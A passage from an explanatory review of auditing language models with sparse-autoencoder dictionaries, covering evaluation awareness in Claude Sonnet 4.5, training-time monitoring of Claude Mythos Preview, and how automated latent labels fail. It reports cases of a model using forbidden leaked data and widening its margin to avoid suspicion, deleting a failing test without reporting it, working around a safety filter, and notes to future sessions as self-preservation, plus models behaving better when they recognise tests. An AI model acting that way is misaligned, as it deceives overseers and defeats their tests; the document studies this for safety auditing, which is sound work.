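Vetter and colleagues then asked where the latents might come from. The developers haven't published the models' training data, so the team instead took a million web documents from an open training corpus and ranked them by how strongly each of 23 latents fired on average. Villain latents responded to fictional characters and dark role-play, and others to accounts of coercion and control. Sarcasm latents responded to mocking prose on almost any subject.

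Fine-tuning a model on a latent's top 1,000 documents raised that latent in 21 of the 23 cases, but did not make the models reliably misaligned. The highest misalignment rate in tests with tidied-up versions of the documents was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Gemma 3 reached 10.4% after fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents, compared with 4.0% for those based on random documents. The subject matter therefore contributes to misalignment, but so does the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style. Ranking documents by how strongly they activate a latent can't establish that such texts taught the model the concept.

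### Directions that fine-tuning creates

All these studies used a dictionary trained before the fine-tuning, so they could detect only changes in latents that already existed. Suppose fine-tuning gives the model a new concept with strength 3. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the sarcasm latent and 0 with every other latent. The sarcasm latent's activation then rises by at most 0.6, and the other 96% of the change, measured by squared length, ends up in the reconstruction error. An auditor would report slightly more sarcasm, or nothing if the rise were too small to put the latent among the 64 that OpenAI's SAE keeps active on each token.

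Using a dictionary trained before fine-tuning was probably a minor problem for GPT-4o, because the fine-tuning was brief and steering with the old latents reversed much of the damage. Wang and colleagues warn that longer training may call for a crosscoder. In Arditi and Chen's experiment, some misbehaviour remained after they removed the ten latents, and it could have come from other latents or from a direction missing from their dictionary. To tell which, an auditor could measure how much of the average difference between the two models' activations the dictionary can reconstruct. If it misses a large part, the auditor could continue training the dictionary on the fine-tuned model and see which latents change most, as Bricken and colleagues proposed in 2024.

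## Dictionary searches in pre-release audits of Claude models

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic used a dictionary to look for anything unexpected that had developed during training, whereas OpenAI's team searched GPT-4o for the cause of a known problem. Anthropic found that latents for fake and fictional material had become more active in tests of misconduct. This raised the possibility that the model behaved well in those tests partly because it recognised them as artificial.

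### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed during training

The results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, a document that reports the developer's tests of it. The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, so the team could use the same SAE to compare an early snapshot with the final model. They ran several sets of texts through both and, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o, ranked the latents by how much their average firing changed.

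Four of the sets tested for misconduct. In the synthetic honeypots, the model acts as an agent with tools and has a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The other three cover blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. The table shows where five latents ranked among those that rose most on each test. A dash means the latent was outside the top ten.

| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
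|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The latent for fake content fires on false statements and made-up terms. The latent for machine-generated text fires on boilerplate and nonsense, and makes the model more likely to write "lorem", the first word of a standard filler text. The rationalism latent, which was the least predictable, fires on discussions of AI safety and on text about websites such as LessWrong, where people often discuss tests like these.

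On the honeypots, the team measured the latents only on the prompts, so the rise can't come from the model's remarks about being tested. On the other three tests, the averages included the model's answers, so such remarks may have contributed. Two control sets help to rule out a general rise in these latents. On ordinary documents, latents barely changed, and on random chat questions, most of the large changes were in latents related to conversation format. But the honeypots closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise that style of scenario in particular.

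The first four latents in the table account for only 10 of the 40 entries in the four top-ten lists. A latent for colons after field names in structured data appears in three lists, as often as the one for machine-generated text. The sexual roleplay latent also appears in three lists and ranks first for financial crime, but Anthropic left it out of the follow-up experiments. It might respond to roleplay in general, which would fit the theme of fiction, or it might indicate something else. The candidates came from ranking latents by change, and people then judged which ones fit together.

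The team also looked at the latents that had fallen most. On the honeypots and similar tests, these included one for harmful AI characters who speak mystically and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic interprets both falls as signs that the model's alignment had really improved. On questions about the model's opinions of itself, humans and society, the latent that fell most represents an AI reflecting on itself, so post-training may have made the model less inclined to answer such questions reflectively. But if the averages included the model's answers, the fall may show only that the final model wrote less about itself, which an auditor could see by reading the answers.

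No latents for deception or secrecy appeared among the changes. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence against strategic deception and says the experiments are far from airtight. The ranking also can't reveal a deception latent that was equally active in the early snapshot and the final model, because its average activation would not have changed.

A method without a dictionary supported the main finding. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The team exaggerated the difference between two models' scores:

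amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If the new model gives a token a score of 2 and the old one gives it 1, setting α to 1 produces an amplified score of 3. When the team amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the resulting text identified the honeypots as tests more often, and frequently earlier. In one scenario, the amplified version mentioned a test when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not.

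### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Anthropic calls a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in more than 80% of the honeypots, and models rarely do anything harmful after saying so. If a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, discarding the transcripts that mention one won't remove every case of evaluation awareness.

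The team therefore suppressed 14 directions they suspected of representing evaluation awareness. Four were the latents for fake content, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety. Six more were latents for ideas such as imagination or living in a simulation. The team computed the last four from contrasting prompts, for example one that describes a scenario as fictional and one that describes it as real.

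The unmodified model took no misaligned actions in 100 honeypot scenarios. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For most directions, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to 1–5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Suppressing ten random latents reduced mentions of tests by less and led to no misaligned actions. Claude Sonnet 4, without any intervention, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the same scenarios.

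The random latents produced no misaligned actions, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance of the model would have had the same effect. If each was tested on all 100 honeypots, that is zero in 1,000 attempts, and eight or nine in 100 is unlikely to be chance. A single misaligned action in 100 is much weaker evidence of a direction's effect. Latents that are active in the honeypots but unrelated to fakery, such as one for business email, would be a stricter control.

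Anthropic raises the alternative explanation that a direction may combine two concepts. If it represents both "this is a test" and "behave ethically", suppressing it weakens both, and the experiment isn't evidence about evaluation awareness. The team consider this less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the passages associated with the latents don't seem to be about ethics.

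Their argument is weaker for the latent for fake or suspicious content. That latent also promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious", and many of the honeypots involve covering up misconduct, so suppressing it could make the model less likely to recognise fraud without changing whether the scenario seems real. Some other results count against this reading. In a separate set of automated audits, the direction that contrasts fictional with real scenarios also increased several kinds of bad behaviour. In one audit with the fake-content latent suppressed, the model still recognised the wrongdoing: it used private data to train a system while writing that this violated the stated policy.

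The effect of suppression varied a lot between tests. On 50 research sabotage scenarios, it raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate was above 40%. On the financial crime test, the rate stayed at zero. These results suggest that evaluation awareness accounts for part of the improvement over the earlier model and that much of it has other causes.

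The team also tested whether the latents predict behaviour when nobody interferes with the model. They ran each of the 100 honeypots ten times on the early snapshot, because the final model mentioned tests so often that too few other runs remained. Among runs that didn't mention a test, the four latents distinguished misaligned from good behaviour slightly better than chance, and less well when the team used only the prompts. Suppressing these latents can change the overall rate of misaligned behaviour, but an auditor could not rely on them to predict whether a particular run would be misaligned.

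The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked, compared with earlier models. Anthropic therefore suspects that the model could already recognise tests early in post-training and that this recognition later became more prominent. In Anthropic's interpretation, recognising a test may simply make ethical principles more salient. When the steered model misbehaved, it mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing its own goals, which fits this account better than a plan to fool the testers.

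### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

In February 2026, Anthropic again used dictionary latents in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, alongside other methods of reading the model's activations. Two months later, it reported a larger effort in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners. The team trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through an intermediate version of the model and used the latents to monitor transcripts from the model's training.

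This search was less open than the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the team began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). A program wrote contrasting prompts for each concept and used them to find matching latents. The team then added notable latents that it had not planned to look for but had come across while reading individual transcripts.

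The program recorded each latent's highest firing strength in each sampled transcript and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the team removed groups where a latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the audited model reading about the concept or writing fiction. The team then read the most worrying cases themselves.

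A threshold of this kind flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for every latent, even if nothing is wrong. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain serious wrongdoing and a latent flags all of them. It will also flag about 999 of the others, so only one flagged transcript in 11 is a real case. The latent therefore narrows the transcripts to a number small enough to read, but showing that something went wrong depends mostly on sorting and reading them.

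One flagged case involved a latent for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing. The task required Claude Mythos Preview to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool to do so. The latent fired as the model considered emptying the files instead, which it then did. The workaround solved the task, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral. The latent may have fired because the model represented the action as wrong or because it expected to apologise for it. The example doesn't show that the latent influenced what the model did.

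A more serious case involved an early version of the model. The user had forbidden it to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task, but it wrote too broad a search and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number and widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Latents for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion fired as it did so, and latents for rationalising theft and "just following orders" fired when it reasoned that it had seen the answer by accident.

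The model's written reasoning already said that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so a reader could have caught the deception without a dictionary. The latents might have added more at the earlier step, when the model wrote the search. None of the worrying ones fired then, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the leak was accidental. That may well be right, but it depends on the dictionary having latents for such concepts, and nobody has reported how well it covers them.

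Secrecy latents don't always indicate a guilty intention either. In another episode, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, so the model planned to leave a place for the user to add it later. Latents for secrecy, evasion and policy violation fired even though the text didn't mention concealment. Another tool, which translates activations into short descriptions, suggested that the model represented its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the model getting around a check, but didn't show that it regarded this as wrong.

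### Latents that can encourage or prevent an action

The team found that raising a latent for dangerous behaviour can reduce that behaviour. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed for a task and searched the computer's memory for them. When the team strongly raised a latent for unsafe and risky code, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. Lowering the latent also reduced the search for credentials, but the model then carried on by ordinary means without considering the risky method.

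In some other scenarios, moderate steering towards such a latent made misconduct more common, while stronger steering led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that these latents represent both an action and its bad connotation, so a small increase makes the action more salient and a large one triggers a refusal. To support this, the team compared the unsafe-code latent with directions for emotions like the 171 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ten most similar emotions were all unpleasant and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. These three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the latent, so the comparison adds little evidence to the steering results.

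An active latent for wrongdoing is therefore ambiguous to an auditor even if its label is right, because it may be helping to cause the action or to prevent it. Comparisons between stages of training are also complicated, because the team found that the effects of individual latents often changed during post-training, and found no clear correlation between a latent's effect on behaviour and how much its firing had changed. The search on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ranked latents by this change in firing. The ranking was useful for suggesting experiments, but the later result is a good reason not to treat the largest rise as the most important one.

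The team had more success with other kinds of direction when they studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made these actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. Directions for frustration and for a perfectionist or cautious character made them less common. The team had listed all these emotions and personality traits in advance, so only their effects were surprising.

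### A concept the dictionary seems to have missed

In one training episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. On about 10% of the tokens, the tool that describes activations in words produced phrases about a grader, including worries about a penalty for deleting tests. The model's own text never mentioned grading, although its instructions had said that passing tests would earn most of its reward.

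The dictionary produced a latent for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the dictionary was too small to have learned one. The tool sometimes invents details, so its descriptions could also be wrong, but the team trusts a theme more when it recurs on many tokens. If the descriptions are right, an auditor with only the dictionary would have had no sign that the model was representing a grader, which was probably one of the most useful things to know about the episode. The team did not test whether this representation affected the model's behavior.

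### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these analyses, because the company has published neither the models nor the dictionaries. It has published some of the passages on which the latents it discusses fire, so readers can roughly check those latents' labels. But it selected the Mythos Preview episodes from many more, and it analysed early versions of the model that may have behaved differently from the final one. The published examples also don't show how often the guilt latent fires as strongly in harmless episodes, which readers would need to know to judge how much its firing means.

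Anthropic also has an interest in some of the conclusions. It had little to gain from reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may behave better because it recognises tests, since this makes its own safety tests look less reliable. Several methods also support that finding. Outsiders have less reason to rely on the reported absence of deception latents, which is more convenient for Anthropic and comes from a search that could easily have missed them.

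### Later system cards

By July 2026, Anthropic had changed its main method for these investigations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 analyzes model internals with natural language autoencoders instead of a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained these autoencoders to describe activations in ordinary sentences. For the Opus 5 analysis, a Claude model read the descriptions and looked for information that the transcript left out. Recurring themes included an imagined grader, user approval that nobody had given, and notes to future sessions as a form of self-preservation. One possible reason for the change is that, in the Mythos Preview episode, the descriptions had revealed the grader and the dictionary had not.

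Later audits also score how often evaluation awareness seems to shape what a model does. To reach the threshold, a transcript must show a link between the internal readings and a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached it, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did estimate this, by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the suspected directions. The percentages can't replace that comparison, because they don't show whether the model would have behaved worse if it had believed the scenario was real.

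## How latents are labelled automatically and how labels go wrong

Language models write and score most of the labels that auditors search. A wrong label can lead an auditor to investigate a latent that has nothing to do with minds, or to miss one that does.

### From neurons to dictionaries

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method to describe single neurons in GPT-2, and researchers later applied it to dictionaries. GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's firing strength on each token and wrote a short description. In a second step, called simulation, GPT-4 saw only the description and predicted the firing strength on each token. The score was the correlation between the predictions p and the true strengths a:

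r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Suppose a neuron fires at 0, 0, 8 and 2 on the four words "Tom was ashamed yesterday", and the predictions are 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.97. Predictions ten times as large would get the same score, because correlation ignores scale.

When OpenAI released its neuron explanations, it said that most scored poorly and that even GPT-4 wrote worse ones than humans did. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

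*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates current practice. The team studied 16,384 latents from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For each latent they drew 20 passages, five from each of four bands of firing strength, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label from them. They also took two more labels per latent from Neuronpedia, one written by GPT-4o mini and the other by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Labels are typically 10 to 20 tokens long, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" (*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

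Simulation needs a prediction for every token. Kim and colleagues used three simpler tests instead, in which guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | How it uses the label |
|---|---|
| Simulation | A language model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token |
| Detection | A language model decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage |
| Fuzzing | A language model decides whether the highlighted tokens are ones on which the latent fires |
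| Embedding | A program turns the label and the passages into vectors and checks whether firing passages lie closer to the label |

### Specificity and sensitivity

A label implies that the latent fires when, and only when, the concept is present. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested neuron labels written by GPT-4 against this standard and found high error rates, even among the labels GPT-4 was most confident about.

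Suppose 200 of 10,000 passages describe embarrassment. A latent labelled "embarrassment" fires on 60 passages, and 54 of those describe it. The latent's specificity is 54/60, or 90%. Its sensitivity is 54/200, or 27%.

The latent's low sensitivity barely lowers the label's score on the usual tests. A detection test averages the accuracy on firing passages and the accuracy on non-firing ones. A scorer that recognises embarrassment perfectly gets 90% of the firing passages right. It also gets 98.5% of the non-firing passages right, because only 146 of those 9,940 describe embarrassment. The label therefore scores 94%, although the latent misses nearly three-quarters of the passages that describe embarrassment.

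A high score may not depend on the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. In 91% of the passages where a latent fired, it fired most strongly on the exact middle token. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was highlighted, without using the label, scored 0.979, while the language models that had read the label scored 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it highlighted, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. A rule based only on the number of highlighted tokens scored 0.969 and depended less on this reconstruction.

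The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But because the shortcut was available, 0.838 by itself is poor evidence for a label. Chen also cites work in which dictionaries for networks with random weights scored well. An easy control is to repeat the test with the labels shuffled between latents. On ordinary text cut at random points, one scorer's simulations reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels did carry information in that test.

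Researchers also use automated labels as the correct answers when they test new methods. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines apparent mistakes by a model trained to describe latents. It attributes 43.5% of these to the original automated labels and 27% to the trained model. Most of the rest involved latents that fire too rarely to describe well.

### Labels drawn from the strongest firings

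A labeller that is shown only a latent's strongest firings may describe only a small part of what the latent does. Suppose a latent fires most strongly on passages about widows in mourning, but also fires weakly on any mention of a hospital. The labeller would probably label it "grief", and an auditor who used the latent to find passages about grief would mostly get passages that mention hospitals.

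It helps to sample passages from several bands of firing strength and to score the label separately on each band. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), the labeller saw 40 passages, four from each of ten bands. At low firing strengths, labels for transcoder latents stayed more accurate than labels for SAE latents. An auditor with only one overall score for a latent could ignore its weak firings until they have been checked.

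The strongest firings can also come mostly from one language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Karne selected latents in Gemma 3 27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. In a late layer, these latents failed to fire on 7% of reworded English sentences and 30% of Serbian ones. The failure rate was 26% for Serbian in Latin letters and 35% for the same words in Cyrillic. One latent labelled "political leaders" fired on every version of a sentence about a leader named Hu except the Cyrillic Serbian one.

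The selection favoured English and Russian, so the gap between English and Serbian is probably somewhat exaggerated. That doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets. Karne also notes that when the specific latent doesn't fire, a more general one may, in which case the model hasn't lost the meaning. But an auditor who monitors only a "deception" latent could still miss deception in Serbian. A better labeller wouldn't fix this, because two different labellers gave nearly the same results. The auditor has to test the latent on translations and narrow the label if the latent doesn't fire on them.

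### Labels that are too broad

Suppose a latent fires only when someone is embarrassed by their own social blunder, and the labeller writes "negative emotions". The label fits every passage where the latent fires, and it also scores well against random non-firing passages because few of them express a negative emotion. An auditor who wants to know how the model represents anger might waste time on this latent, and one looking for embarrassment might never find it.

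Showing the labeller passages on which the latent doesn't fire can fix a label that is too broad. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relabelled latents using ten documents on which the latent fired and ten on which it didn't. The non-firing documents should closely resemble the firing ones. Passages about anger, guilt and shyness would help narrow the label "negative emotions", while ten documents about tax law would do little.

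Some latents have no clear pattern, but a labeller will usually describe them anyway. Kim and colleagues asked three experts to sort their latents by whether the labels fitted. In the results, 45% to 51% of the latents were well explained, and nearly all the others, 43% to 46% of the dictionary, had no coherent pattern. These shares are rough, because each expert gave only about 100 latents a final category by hand and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The classifier's decisions agreed poorly with a slower review of 233 latents, while the experts' own decisions agreed with it much better.

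Automatic scores were a poor substitute for expert review. When the team sorted latents by automatic thresholds alone, 58% of the incoherent latents in the review ended up in the well-explained group. Reading the passages is therefore worthwhile, preferably before seeing the label. One expert read the labellers' shared phrases first and later had to reverse three decisions. The two who read the passages first did not have this problem.

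### Labels that name a topic when the latent tracks a word

A latent might fire on the word "feel" in "I feel hurt", "feel free to call" and "the feel of the fabric". If the passages that activate it most strongly happen to be emotional, the labeller may write "emotional experience". The auditor can check this label by testing whether the latent fires on "feel free to call", which isn't about emotion, and on "her hands shook as she read the letter", which conveys emotion without using the word "feel".

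*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the study of 113 yes-or-no tasks, describes a latent that helped to predict whether a historical figure was male. Its label was "references to female individuals", which could mean that the latent responds to words such as "she" and "her" or to a person's gender. Testing it on sentences that name a woman but contain no gendered words would help to tell these two possibilities apart.

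Comparing a label's detection and fuzzing scores can also reveal the error, because a label that does well on detection but badly on fuzzing probably captures the general subject of the passages and misses the particular tokens. Kim and colleagues have their program outline repeated strings of words, which is sensible because one of their experts found surface patterns easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. They also found a latent that fired on "station", "static", "Stanford" and other words beginning with "sta", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Someone who saw the "state" latent fire on political news might easily mistake it for one about governments.

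### Labels that read a mind into dialogue

Conversations contain many stock phrases that people also use to hide or reveal what they think. For example, the label for Claude 3 Sonnet's "I'm fine" latent described positive but insincere replies. A latent for polite answers to "How are you?" would fire on many of the same passages without tracking sincerity.

To separate the two, an auditor could write passages that vary the phrase and the state of mind independently:

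| | Someone is hiding distress | Nobody is hiding anything |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase is present | She wiped her eyes before he came in. "I'm fine," she said. | She came back from a good run. "I'm fine," she said. |
| The phrase is absent | He had lost his job that morning, but he smiled at his guests. | He had won a prize that morning, and he smiled at his guests. |

A latent for insincerity should fire on both passages in the left column, and a latent for the phrase should fire on both in the top row. If the latent being tested fires only on the top-left passage, the original label is about right. The sign of distress has to come before the reply, because a language model's activation on a token depends only on that token and the text before it. The auditor would need many passages of each type, since any single pair differs in other ways.

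### How often latents fail to fire

All these checks are harder when the latent is unreliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested how often latents fail to activate on texts similar to those that normally activate them. The test texts were generated from passages that had activated the latent instead of from its label, so that a bad label couldn't make a good latent look insensitive. In early trials, adding the automated label to the instructions for generating texts made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

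For each latent, the team collected 15 short passages on which it fired. GPT-4.1-mini read them and wrote ten new texts with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity was the share of the new texts on which it fired.

In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, most of the latents tested did well. But of the 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The new texts seem to have been fair tests. People who didn't know where the texts came from judged 79% of those that failed to activate their latent to be indistinguishable from the original passages, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

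Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those of a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in a second collection covering seven types of dictionary. One known cause is that a specific latent can fire in place of a general one. For example, a latent for sadness might not fire on passages about bereavement if the dictionary also has a latent for grief. An auditor can look for this by checking which other latents fire on the missed passages.

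The averages probably overstate how reliable latents are, because the team excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages from 2 million tokens and latents that often stopped firing when the team shortened the passages. This removed 51% of the sampled latents at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. A latent for a character's hidden motive could easily need more context than the ten tokens the team kept on either side, so the results provide little evidence about such latents.

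### Labels for what a latent does

An accurate description of when a latent fires can still miss its function. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes value-like latents from pointer-like latents. Value-like latents represent stable information, such as a city's country. Pointer-like latents support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and the copied word can differ each time.

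In one experiment, researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that assigned arbitrary answers to pairs of random words. The model then had to find one of the pairs in a list and give its answer. The researchers looked for latents that fired just before the answer on at least 90% of prompts, and found nine in one dictionary. Switching off all nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while switching off nine other latents with similar activity left it at 94% on average. A labeller that looked for a shared topic in these prompts would find only random words, even though the latents are important for the task.

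The team then measured what each latent does to the output:

effect = scores for the next token without the latent − scores with it

This gives one number for every possible next token, and together these numbers form a direction that the team can compare between prompts. Suppose a latent helps the model retrieve the name of the character who holds a certain belief. Removing it lowers the score for "Anna" in one story and for "Tom" in another. The two effects point in nearly unrelated directions, although the latent has the same function in both stories.

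Across four tasks and three dictionaries, the team made 239 selections of pointer-like latents. Only three had a consistent effect direction, and three more had effects confined to a few directions. Of the 10,632 value-like latents with enough data, only 25 had a consistent direction, but between 14% and 36%, depending on the dictionary, had effects with some simpler structure.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) explains that some pipelines label a latent by steering with it and describing how the output changes. This should work well for a latent that reliably produces refusals, but it would work badly for the latent in the belief example, which might get the label "the name Anna" from one story. A better check changes the names but keeps the role the same, then tests whether switching off the latent makes the model worse at questions about that role.

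Hoang and colleagues studied one layer of one small model, and none of their tasks involved social understanding, so we don't yet know whether dictionaries contain pointer-like latents for beliefs or relationships. If they do, a search through input-based labels would probably miss them.

### What labelling errors do to a search

Even a fairly accurate labeller can produce a list that is mostly wrong, because latents about minds are rare. Suppose 500 of 100,000 latents concern minds, and the labeller gives a mind-related label to 80% of these and to 1% of the others. A search for mind-related labels then returns 400 latents that concern minds and 995 that don't, so 29% of the results are right. The search misses the other 100 latents about minds.

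The false flags are the easier problem. Suppose the auditor tests every flagged latent on near misses and on passages where the word appears without the meaning or the meaning without the word. If these tests keep 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, the list then has 360 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so about 78% of the flags are correct. The tests also remove 40 correct flags, which adds 40 latents to those already missed.

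Using more labellers would recover some of the missed latents. If three labellers made independent errors and the auditor flagged a latent whenever any of them mentioned minds, the auditor would find 496 of the 500 mind-related latents but also flag about 2,955 others by mistake, so only 14% of the flags would be right. Real labellers would recover fewer because they often read similar passages and make the same mistakes.

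To find the 100 latents that the first search missed, the auditor could run varied passages about people's thoughts and feelings through the model, alongside matched passages without them, and examine the unflagged latents that fire more on the first set. This would be more efficient than reading a random sample of the unflagged latents, because only about one in 1,000 of them concerns minds. It may still miss a latent for a state of mind that the auditor didn't think to include in the passages.

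## Tests against random networks and known answers

A latent labelled "sadness" may fire reliably on sad words and still reveal little about the model, because those words are already in the input text. To find out how much of a dictionary comes from what a model has learned, researchers have trained dictionaries on networks with random weights. They have also held parts of the dictionary at random values and tested dictionaries on artificial data with known answers.

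### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model.

| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Used the ordinary model |
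| Step 0 | Used the model's weights from before its training began |
| Fully re-randomised | Replaced all weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output |
| Noise control | Used the trained weights but gave a token a new random input vector every time it appeared |

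They sampled 100 latents from each dictionary, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels mainly with the fuzzing test. In the largest model they studied, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions scored relatively poorly in the smallest models, which may be why Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model found a clear difference between trained and random weights.

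The dictionaries for random networks also reconstructed activations about as well as those for trained networks, and much better than those for the noise control. An auditor could not have told from the label scores and reconstruction error alone whether the model had learned anything.

A search for social concepts would have turned up some of the latents from random networks. In a fully re-randomised model, one latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described people or entities with authority over something. In a step 0 model, another latent fired on "trainers", even when the word meant shoes, and its label began with people who train others.

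### How words pass through a random network

A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same input in the same way every time. Suppose the embedding of "sad" is (1, 0), the embedding of "table" is (0, 1), and a random layer multiplies each of them by the matrix

W = [1 −2; 3 1]

Suppose a random network maps "sad" to (1, 3) and "table" to (−2, 1). The network has learned nothing about either word, but (1, 3) appears whenever the text contains "sad", so a dictionary trained on these activations can learn it as a direction. The labeller will then see a latent that fires on "sad".

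The same holds when several concepts overlap. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then the layer's output is Wx = (WD)z. The layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse firing strengths z unchanged. Real networks also have non-linear steps such as ReLU, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with a ReLU and found that the sparse structure was still visible. When they used word vectors instead, the random network's output was easier to reconstruct sparsely than its input. Random networks may therefore add some apparent structure as well as preserve structure in the input, and the team leaves open which effect matters more in language models.

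The noise control supports this explanation. It keeps all the trained weights, but "sad" no longer has a consistent vector, and the control's latents are nearly impossible to label. Language may also be unusually likely to produce readable latents in an untrained model, because many meaningful words are rare. The team cites a study of chess models, where a useful concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to a single rare symbol in the input. In that study, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

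If a "sadness" latent fires only on "sad" and "sadly", it gives an auditor no reason to think that the model connects these words with loss, tears or a wish to be alone. A trained model may well make these connections, but the latent and its label would look much the same if it didn't. A latent that also fires when a character's dog has died and the text contains no emotion words would be good evidence that it does.

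### A measure of abstractness

Heap and colleagues propose a simple way to separate latents that respond to one word from latents that respond to something broader. They take the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and calculate the share of its total activation that falls on each distinct token. If these shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A latent with 90% of its activation on "sad" and 10% on "sadly" has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while one that fires equally on 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits.

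In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. The random networks generally had lower entropy and showed no such rise. The difference was even clearer among individual latents. In the random networks, latents that fired on many different tokens usually had poor label scores, and only the trained models had such latents with accurate labels. The average label score does not reveal these latents, which are probably the ones an auditor cares about most.

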